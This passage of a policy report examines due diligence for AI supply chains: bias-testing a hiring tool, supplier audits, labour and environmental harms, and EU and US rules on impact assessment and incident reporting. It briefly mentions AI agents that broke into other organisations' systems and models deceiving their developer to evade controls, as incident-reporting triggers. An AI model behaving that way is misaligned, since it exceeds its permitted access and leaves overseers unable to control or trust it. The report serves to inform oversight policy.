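An audit clause would give an employer access to the vendor's files but not the developer's, unless the developer had given the vendor similar rights that it could pass on. Audits also take money and skill, so a small employer might never use the right it had negotiated. The vendor's ten customers could instead share the cost of a single audit, which would also interrupt the vendor's staff only once.

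### Testing the tool locally

The employer does not need anyone's secrets to test how the tool responds to age. It could take 200 old CVs, remove the names, make two versions of each with different graduation dates, and run all 400 through the tool before buying it. Suppose it gets these results:

| The tool's decision | Pairs of CVs |
|---|---|
| Selects both versions | 46 |
| Selects only the version with the recent date | 14 |
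| Selects only the version with the early date | 2 |
| Rejects both versions | 138 |

The tool selects 60 of the CVs with recent dates (30%) and 48 of those with early dates (24%). The 16 split decisions divide 14 to 2 in favour of recent dates. If the date made no difference, the chance of a division at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.4%.

Monitoring real applicants would take about five months to detect a gap of this size. The paired test is much faster because it compares two versions of the same CV, so differences in ability cancel out. A deployer could also finish it before the tool scored any real applicants.

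The test is a partial answer to Cobbe and colleagues, because the employer can find this harm without knowing anything about the labellers. A company can therefore assess some risks that start beyond its horizon. Their argument is stronger for harms that do not show up in the scores, such as a security weakness at the developer. It also holds for identifying causes, because the employer would know that early dates lower scores but not whether the labels or the vendor's prompt caused this.

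A paired test can find only the effects of the differences its designers chose to vary. This one would miss a tool that ignored dates but marked applicants down for outdated job titles. Changing only the date can also create an unexplained career gap, which the tool might penalise for a different reason. The vendor's terms may also restrict testing, so a deployer has good reason to agree testing rights before signing.

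### Incident reports and control points

An employer that found the age gap could also report it, so that the vendor's nine other customers could check their own results straight away. They would need the report to state which version of the tool was involved, what it was used for, and how many people were affected out of what total.

Few organisations share this much. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 foundation model providers and found moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations among the leaders and limited progress among the rest. Some providers voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. An age gap could easily go unreported because it is not a security breach.

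The OECD advises companies to focus on "control points", the stages of a supply chain where much of the supply passes through a few companies. The idea is familiar from minerals, where ore from many mines goes through a few smelters, so a buyer that can't visit every mine can at least ask the smelters what they check.

In AI, the obvious control points are the large model developers and cloud companies. If one of them published its age-test results as numbers, every vendor using the model could add its own effect to them, which would take far less work than thousands of separate questionnaires. But these are also the companies a small deployer can influence least, so the advice is more useful to large buyers and groups of small ones. Control points also cannot replace local checks, because no developer or cloud company knows whom the employer rejected.

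### When the model changes

Everything the employer has learned applies to one version of the tool. Developers often update their models, and Cobbe and colleagues note that service agreements commonly let providers change or withdraw a product at will. If the provider updates the tool without notice, the employer's impact assessment no longer describes the tool it is using. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major model every 110 days. If a vendor adopted each new model at that rate, an annual assessment would be out of date in less than four months.

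Silent updates also make monitoring less reliable. Suppose a model with no age gap runs for three months, and its replacement, with a six-point gap, runs for two. The average gap over the five months is 2.4 points, which the employer would probably attribute to chance. If the employer knew the date of the change, it could analyse the two versions separately.

All 13 developers in the index published a change log for their models, but six disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions. A change log helps the employer only if the employer knows which model the vendor uses, and it will not include changes the vendor makes to its own prompt. The vendor can sometimes request a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one, but only until the developer withdraws that version.

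The employer can check for unannounced changes itself by rescoring the same 100 of its test pairs every month. This would add about 12% to the number of CVs it pays to score. If the scores moved by more than they usually vary between runs, the employer would know that something had changed and could repeat the full test, but it would still have to ask the vendor what had changed.

### Open-weight models

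A vendor can avoid unannounced updates from the developer by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The model then stays the same until the vendor changes it. The vendor and independent researchers can also test it as often as they like.

Downloading a model does not reveal how the developer made it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Even with the complete model, the vendor would not know who had labelled the CVs.

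The developer, meanwhile, may learn nothing about how people use the model. According to Partnership on AI, a provider that hosts its own model can track how and why people use it without compromising their privacy, but reporting on the impact of open models faces significant practical obstacles. When the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the developer receives no requests, logs or complaints unless somebody sends them. Even if the employer reported the age gap and the developer corrected the model, the developer could not replace the copies other companies had already downloaded, and might not know who had them.

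## Can internal checks reach harms to workers, data subjects and the environment upstream?

An employer can test how a hiring tool scores applicants, but the scores will not show how the contractor treated the people who labelled the CVs. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that assessments, audits and certificates for AI deal mostly with harms to individuals from finished systems, and overlook harms that occur while companies gather materials and data and build the systems.

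Their map, shortened here, sorts harms by stage and by who suffers them. Collective harms affect people as members of a group, such as a workforce or an indigenous community, while societal harms affect a whole society.

| | Resource extraction | Resource processing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Exploitative labour; data theft | Exploitative labour; use of personal data without consent | Manipulation; physical harm; unfair surveillance |
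| **Collective** | Exploitation of marginalised or indigenous groups | Harms to a group's privacy | Discrimination against a group; exploitation of gig workers |
| **Societal** | Loss of natural resources and biodiversity | Chemical waste; water use; emissions from training | Wider inequality; less trust in institutions |

Extraction includes data as well as minerals, so copying people's photographs from the web belongs in the same column as mining cobalt. The hiring tool's age gap is a collective harm in the last column, deployment, and nearly all the checks in the example so far concern that column. The map does not estimate how many people suffer each harm, so a company can use it to look for gaps but not to decide where to start.

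Thomas and colleagues propose impact assessment, monitoring and internal audit as internal safeguards across the whole supply chain. They also want independent audits and certification to check the results.

### Labour, data and pollution

**Labour.** Sama labelled data in Kenya and Uganda, and its clients have included Meta and Microsoft. In 2023, it invited Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, to assess its working conditions. Sama first scored zero out of ten, then five after making 24 changes and commitments. In its follow-up, Fairwork (2025) gave Sama three and could not confirm that it had carried out seven of the 24. This time Fairwork gave no credit for promises that had not led to improvements, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse.

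Sama paid more than the legal minimum wage, but workers said that meetings, corrections to their work and wellness sessions could be unpaid. Sama changed its overtime policy after Fairwork raised this.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers. In the survey, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs. The survey was small and voluntary, and took place during mass layoffs, so its percentages may not be typical. The problem also exists in richer countries. A study by CWA, a US trade union, found that data workers in the United States also worked for big technology companies through complex networks of contractors.

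In 2025, Rachel Hong and co-authors examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web for training AI models. They found passports, credit cards and more than 800 CVs and cover letters belonging to real people. From this sample, they estimated that the full collection contains hundreds of millions of images with personal information, including faces. A hiring tool could pass every test for age bias even if its developer had trained the model on strangers' job applications.

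**Environment.** In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US legal non-profit, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The data centre's owner, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had applied for a permit for only 15. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The county approved 15 of them that July. Outsiders provided the evidence of the extra turbines, although xAI must have known how many it was running.

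### Extending the three layers upstream

For an **impact assessment**, the developer would need to know who labelled its data, including any subcontractors, what they were paid and what they saw. It would also need to ask the labellers, preferably without their managers present. Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff, so Fairwork found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media.

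Thomas and colleagues point to three existing kinds of assessment that a developer could combine. Human rights assessments can trace harms along a supply chain, environmental assessments often come with legal duties to publish and consult, and social assessments have helped communities affected by mining and construction take part in decisions. However, most human rights methods suit industries with an obvious physical presence, and environmental work on AI has focused more on energy and carbon than on water, mining or wildlife.

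Combining them would also reveal trade-offs. A developer might switch to renewable electricity to reduce emissions, but storing that electricity could require more lithium-ion batteries and therefore more cobalt. Over 70% of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40,000 children work in the mines there.

**Monitoring** upstream needs figures that suppliers hold and may prefer not to share.

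| Subject | What the developer could request | What the figure could hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Monthly pay divided by all hours worked | Work that nobody records as work |
| **Working conditions** | Sick leave, resignations, hours spent on disturbing material | Illness that workers are afraid to report |
| **Energy** | Electricity and fuel use at each site, including on-site generators | How much of it a particular model used |
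| **Water** | Monthly use, compared with the local supply | Shortages on particular days |

The pay figure shows why the definition matters. Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya was about $238 from August 2025, or $1.49 an hour for 160 paid hours. The women in WageIndicator's survey worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. If a Sama worker on the lowest salary did the same, their real hourly rate would fall by 11% to $1.32, but payroll records would not show the drop.

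Workers can sometimes check their employer's figures. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used the EU's data protection law for this in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*.

Energy use is easier to measure than working conditions, but companies have no agreed way to calculate an AI system's carbon footprint. More reporting does not necessarily help. Google published at least 17 sustainability reports in 2021, and Thomas and colleagues say that such reporting by AI companies contains little about harms from AI development.

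Internal audit is the hardest of the three safeguards to extend to suppliers, because a developer's auditors have no authority over other companies. They can still examine the developer's purchasing. They could check whether staff had a complete list of labelling contractors, whether anyone had compared prices with wages, and whether contractors had fixed earlier problems. To see a contractor's records, they would need audit rights or an outside auditor whom the contractor accepts.

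### What other industries have learned from supplier audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands have sent auditors to their suppliers for decades. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits to see what affected the number of violations that auditors reported. Auditors reported fewer in four situations:

- The audit team had less training or experience.
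- The supplier paid for the audit.
- An auditor had inspected the same factory before.
- Everyone on the team was male.

The researchers could not know how many violations each factory actually had. For example, a supplier willing to pay for an audit might have less to hide, which would also produce fewer reported violations.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence about payment. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and co-authors (2013) had some plants use randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within its pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment shows that better-designed audits can reduce harm as well as improve reports, but not how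 much payment alone mattered, because it changed several things at once.

A badly designed audit can be worse than no audit. In August 2012, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate for good working conditions. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Without the certificate, buyers might have asked about the fire exits.

Auditors touring a labelling company may see few signs of harm, because an office looks much the same whether or not people are working unpaid or have spent the day looking at violent images. The findings on training and payment probably still apply, but auditors would need to rely more on private interviews and time records than on the tour.

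### Nineteen thousand suppliers

A company has to identify its suppliers before it can audit them. Thomas and colleagues cite the chip maker Intel, which took more than four years to understand a supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. These figures come from Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, who were describing Intel's attempt to keep Congolese tantalum out of its processors, so that time was spent tracing a single metal.

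Suppose each audit takes one auditor five working days, including travel and the report. An auditor who works 220 days a year could visit 44 suppliers. A team of 20 would therefore need almost 22 years to visit all 19,000 once, and many of the suppliers would have changed by then.

Companies therefore have to visit the suppliers that seem riskiest, judging only by the risks they have heard about. Kenya's data labellers have unions, lawyers and journalists who publicise their conditions. Labellers in a country without these might be treated worse and still seem to be at lower risk. A company could choose some of the suppliers it visits at random, which would give it some chance of discovering such cases.

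### Cause, contribute or directly linked

A firm can't put right every harm in its supply chain, so what the OECD expects of it depends on its involvement in the harm. In the hiring example, the contractor might not pay its labellers for meetings and corrections.

| Involvement | Who, in the example | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The contractor, which withholds the pay | Stop, and put right the harm |
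| **Contribute** | The developer, if its prices or deadlines encourage unpaid work | Stop contributing, put right its share of the harm, and press the contractor to change |
| **Directly linked** | The vendor, whose tool depends on the labels | Use its influence, and build more if necessary, to get others to prevent or reduce the harm |

A contribution has to be substantial, and firms may disagree about what that means. Suppose a labeller processes 40 CVs an hour, or 6,400 a month, and the developer pays four cents for each. The contractor receives $256 a month for her work. If it pays her Sama's minimum of $238, it has $18 left for her computer, desk and manager. The developer would struggle to argue that its price had nothing to do with the unpaid hours. Doubling the price would add $40,000 to the cost of labelling a million CVs, which most developers of large models could easily afford.

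Firms have an incentive to describe themselves as directly linked to a harm, since only those that cause or contribute to it are expected to remedy it. SOMO, a Dutch research group, says big technology companies influence data workers' conditions by pushing down prices, setting tight deadlines and moving contracts between suppliers. If so, many of them probably contribute to harm. Global Fairness Initiative's *Informality Accountability and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa* (2026) adds that companies often use layers of subcontractors to get cheap labour while avoiding responsibility for abuses.

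A company's involvement in a harm can also change. In one of the OECD's examples, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys images from a supplier whose workers say labelling graphic pictures has damaged their mental health. The company is directly linked to this harm, and if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to it. An impact assessment can therefore increase what the OECD expects of a company, because the company can no longer say it didn't know.

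### Should AI specialists deal with cobalt?

The OECD's AI guidance leaves mining and hardware components to separate guidance, so a developer that used only the AI guidance could examine its labelling contractors carefully and never consider who mined the metals in its chips.

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups, complains more broadly that the guidance fails to set out the many risks to people and the environment, though it credits the guidance with applying all six steps of due diligence to AI and stressing consultation with the people affected. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports a similar criticism from trade unions. The OECD says it avoided focusing on particular risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. The guidance does give examples, including the skin cancer labellers and data centres that use too much water,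 but a purchasing manager who has never thought about labellers would find a list of common harms more useful.

Leaving hardware out is easier to defend, because cobalt also goes into phones and cars, and workers were badly treated in supply chains long before anyone trained a large model. Thomas and colleagues call the objection that such harms are therefore not a matter for AI assurance "not incorrect but misguided". They argue that companies should build AI assurance into their existing supply chain checks, and adapt those checks where AI makes an old harm worse or creates a new one.

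They are right that a harm matters no less because other industries share it. But the objection is a good reason not to give all the work to AI specialists, who are unlikely to know much about mines. The company's purchasing department may already have people who do. However, a supplier programme designed for factories could easily miss labelling and web scraping. It therefore makes sense for the AI impact assessment to cover labelling, training data and the energy used for training, while the existing supplier programme covers minerals and components. Internal auditors can then check that the two together leave nothing out.

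### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive applies to companies in general, not only to those that make AI. It will require very large companies to identify and address harms to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their supply chains. The EU narrowed it considerably in February 2026. The European Commission gives these terms:

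| | Current rule |
|---|---|
| **EU companies covered** | Those with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| **Non-EU companies covered** | Those with over €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU |
| **Deadline for national laws** | 26 July 2028 |
| **Companies must comply** | From 26 July 2029 |
| **Companies must report** | For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2030 |
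| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Some franchise and licensing businesses qualify at lower thresholds. The amendments cut the number of companies covered by about 70%, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a figure of 2,907 still covered. A large developer might be among them, but the labelling contractor almost certainly would not. Its treatment of workers would matter legally only as part of a bigger company's supply chain.

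The European Union's amended *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers upstream work from the extraction of raw materials to the development of a product or service, which appears to include both cobalt mining and CV labelling. Downstream, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products. A developer would therefore have duties towards its labellers but not towards the applicants its customers reject. Thomas and colleagues found almost the opposite emphasis in AI assurance.

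Companies may start with information that is reasonably available and then look more closely at the areas where harm seems most likely and most severe. They may question a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. This spares small firms from too many questionnaires, but a developer could still ask them about unpaid hours, since few others would have that information. Suppliers may protect trade secrets, but they cannot use secrecy to hide who their subcontractors are.

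The directive also requires a company that asks a small or medium-sized supplier for contractual promises to verify that the supplier keeps them. The company normally pays for any independent verification, a rule that fits the evidence from Short and her co-authors. The verifier must be completely independent of the company, so the company's internal auditors would not qualify.

If nothing else works, the company must suspend the relationship where the law allows, unless that would clearly do more harm than the original problem. Sama shows how much harm losing a client can do. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reported the redundancies in April, and by November Sama was closing down, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Whatever Meta's reasons for leaving, labellers who have lost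 their jobs do not benefit from a later client's better standards.

People who are harmed may find it hard to sue. Rühl (2026) explains in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that the 2026 amendments removed the requirement for every EU country to let victims claim damages for breaches of the directive. She urges countries to allow such claims anyway. Without them, a Kenyan labeller might have to rely on a European regulator to take up her case.

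The directive could still change before it applies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (November 2026) called it a threat to the American economy and US sovereignty. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) reports that the EU has promised the United States that the directive will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. It adds that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that companies need to comply. This could make a chip's materials harder to trace, even for a company willing to spend years on the task.

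## Which laws require these layers, and when must findings go to an outside body?

The due diligence directive applies to large companies of every kind. AI-specific laws cover impact assessment and monitoring in more detail, but as of December 2026 most of them either apply only to governments or have not taken effect. The EU's AI Act, for example, will class the hiring tool as high-risk, but the vendor and the employer will not have to meet the resulting duties for at least another year.

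### The EU's postponed dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed uses**, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
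| **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Older systems intended for public authorities** | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The delay for hiring tools is 16 months. If the employer in the example were in the EU, its tool would reject about 80 more older applicants in that time than it would without the age gap.

Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including those sold afterwards. A vendor that made its first sale in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. It would also have a reason to describe each update as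 minor, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

### Who has to assess impacts

| Rule | Who must assess | Applies from | Would it bind a private employer that uses a hiring tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 27** | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | Only if it provides public services |
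| **Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making** | Federal departments | April 2020 | No |
| **US memorandum M-25-21** | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | April 2026 | No |
| **South Korea's AI Basic Act** | Companies that offer high-impact AI, which must "endeavour" to assess it | January 2026 | No, though it encourages the vendor |
| **Colorado's 2026 law** | Nobody | January 2027 | No, but the employer would have other duties |

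The EU's version is called a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27*, a web page with the text of the rule, lists what the assessment must contain: how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it could affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The organisation must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it when something changes.

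The organisation must also send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, but it doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. It may reuse an assessment from a similar case or one written by the vendor. That saves work, but if the vendor had missed the age gap, every customer that reused its assessment would have missed it too.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard for public bodies, so national authorities can require stricter scrutiny before a system goes into use. The paper contrasts this with the duties of companies that supply high-risk systems, which are the same across the EU.

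The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations in the EU, including private employers, to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people. Automated scoring of job applicants would usually qualify. If the risk would still be high after the planned controls, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it starts. But the employer itself judges the remaining risk, so one that underestimates it may not consult the authority.

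Canada's directive requires the scored questionnaire. Departments had until June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the 2025 amendments.

The US memorandum, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, monitor it in use, assess its impact, and have someone who did not build the system review the assessment. They must stop using a system that does not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, so the final decision stays inside the agency.

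South Korea relies more on persuasion. Its law classes hiring as a high-impact use, but companies are only expected to make an effort to assess the effects on people's rights. Government buyers are supposed to favour assessed products, which could influence vendors that want public contracts but would matter little to those that sell only to private employers.

Colorado has moved away from requiring impact assessments. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies that use high-risk AI to assess its impact every year and to tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it. The state delayed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, before those duties took effect. Businesses had criticised the act's broad requirements for risk management and impact assessment, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The new law concentrates on notice, record-keeping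 and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the technology to include software that uses personal data to produce scores, such as the hiring tool. The law covers decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. Telling applicants that software scored them will help those with a reason to complain, but a rejected applicant cannot see a gap between age groups. Only somebody with all the records can find one, and a duty to assess impacts would have given the employer more reason to look.

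### Monitoring duties for vendors and deployers

The AI Act divides monitoring between the "provider", which in the hiring example is the vendor, and the deployer.

Under Article 72, the vendor must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* page shows that this data may come from deployers, and that the analysis should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The vendor could therefore combine results from its ten customers and find the age gap in about two weeks. But the article sets no minimum sample, no list of groups to compare and no threshold for action. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the plan, but will now publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools.

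Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it, and must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the vendor writes. If the vendor tells the employer to watch for garbled CVs but does not mention age, the employer could follow the instructions exactly and never compare age groups.

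If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authority and stop using the tool. This duty is unusually strong, because most of the others only require a document. However, it makes the decision to monitor awkward, since a private monthly comparison could oblige the employer to suspend a tool it depends on, and without the comparison it may never have a reason to.

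If the employer controls the tool's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. That is slightly longer than the five months it would need to detect the age gap, but the logs might not include the rejected CVs.

The July amendments removed two obstacles to monitoring. The first was uncertainty about sensitive data. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health data, to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. Age was never in this legal category. Deployers may not pass the data to anyone else, so the vendor's ten customers still couldn't pool their records on ethnicity. The amendments explicitly create no duty to look for bias.

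The second obstacle was that suppliers did not answer questions. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including AI models, to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The amendments added fines for breaking this rule. From December 2027, a vendor should have a legal argument for getting answers from a developer that would otherwise ignore it, but the employer gets no equivalent right against the developer.

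### Commitment 8 and internal audit

None of these laws requires a company's internal audit function to examine AI. The closest is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

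Commitment 8 of that chapter asks a developer to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

- **Oversight** of how the company manages the risks belongs to the board or a similar body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the managers whose work creates the risks.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to someone, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
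- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's methods for assessing and reducing the risks are adequate.

This closely resembles the Three Lines Model with a board above it. The code mentions a chief audit executive as someone who could be responsible for assurance, but the company may choose someone else, such as a board committee. The company may also combine internal and external assurance as it sees fit.

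The flexibility is reasonable for a young company that has no auditors yet, but it also lets a developer meet the commitment without a team whose independence, access and budget the board protects. Wells Fargo's auditors had all three protections and still missed the bank's largest problem. Developers must describe the division of responsibilities in a safety framework that they send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore see who is supposed to provide assurance, but it would have to request their findings.

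### When a company must report an incident

A company must report an internal finding to an outside body when the finding meets a legal definition of an incident. The four main sets of rules define incidents differently.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73**, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The national authority where it happened, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
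| **EU code of practice**, for the most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| **California's SB 53**, since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
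| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents involving the most capable models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The July amendments did not postpone the chapter of the Act that contains Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules that define those. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the later dates for incident reports too.

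The reporting period begins when the vendor or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the vendor must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, because a rushed fix could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

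These time limits work best for sudden events. Age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law, so the gap in the example could count as a serious incident. But the 15 days would start only once the employer detected the gap, and would never start if nobody compared the age groups. A strict reporting deadline therefore has little effect without an equally clear duty to check for such problems.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared that September, and Latvijas Banka still describes the guidance as a draft on its page. The guidance is meant to explain how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a company becomes aware of one, the two points a reluctant company would be most likely to dispute.

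California's triggers are much narrower. Nobody is known to have died or been injured because of the Hugging Face intrusion, so SB 53 might not have required a report unless the models had also deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that made catastrophe more likely. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Someone outside the company might then learn about a danger before it causes an incident. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which should make companies more candid but leaves the press and researchers to rely on official summaries.

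All four sets of rules concern reports to authorities, so a company could meet every deadline without telling the people it harmed.

By early December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had counted three major proposals in Congress that would let the US government evaluate and block dangerous models, but none had become law.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

A company's written records of a harm can later be used against it in court. Under US age discrimination law, an employer that knowingly or recklessly breaks the law can owe twice the lost pay. A monthly report showing a gap between age groups, followed by six months of inaction, would give a rejected applicant strong evidence.

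Suppose a successful claim over past rejections would cost the employer $2 million, and applicants have a 5% chance of winning if the employer never checks. A check and a repair would cost $50,000, but the written finding would raise that chance to 10%.

| What the employer does | Check and repair | Expected cost of claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Looks and repairs, with no legal protection | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
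| Looks and repairs, and the law bars claims over what it found | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The invented figures leave out claims over future rejections. A repair would prevent those claims, and including them could easily reverse the first comparison. A court might also treat a company's deliberate failure to check as reckless. Still, the company's lawyers could sensibly advise against a check that its compliance officer wants.

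**Legal privilege** is one way around the problem. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If the employer's lawyers commission the comparison of age groups, the employer may be able to withhold their report. It cannot withhold the underlying facts, so an applicant who sues could still demand the selection rates and repeat the calculation. Sending every document to a lawyer does not help either. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

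Privilege can encourage a company to investigate harms, but it also discourages the company from sharing what it finds. Most US appeals courts hold that a company that shows a privileged report to a regulator can no longer withhold it from other opponents. Sharing the report widely inside the company also risks losing privilege. The engineers who could correct the tool might therefore never read the analysis, and the vendor's other customers would not see it. EU privilege is narrower in at least one field, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations.

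**Safe harbours** protect a company more openly. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or users' feedback. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. These provisions reward companies that look for violations, but the law forbids discrimination only when it is intentional. It would therefore not cover the accidental age gap, and a defence gives little incentive to a company that does not fear a penalty.

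In the US, the older Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender keep the results of a voluntary self-test confidential only if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The rule covers tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, but not analysis of existing loan records. A similar rule for hiring would protect the employer's test with paired CVs but not its monthly comparison of real applicants. For AI, it seems more important to protect analysis of a company's existing records, because they often contain the best evidence of harm.

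A safe harbour should require companies to repair the harm, as this one does, because otherwise a company could protect itself by finding a harm and not fixing it. It should probably also preserve compensation for victims. The third row of the table is cheapest for the employer because the applicants it wrongly rejected receive nothing. A law could waive fines and extra damages for companies that find and correct a harm, while still letting victims recover their losses.

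Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An employer that can no longer pass those costs to its vendor has more reason to check how it uses the tool.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

EU enforcement may soon show how much an outsider can find out about a developer's internal checks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

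The July amendments added powers to enter offices, copy records and question staff. These powers apply to certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model, and are separate from the powers over the models.

The first test concerns the agents that broke into other organisations' systems. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on what the Commission's Henna Virkkunen described as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Office had decided that the documents the companies had published voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. That decision looks sensible, because OpenAI's first announcement left out two internal warnings.

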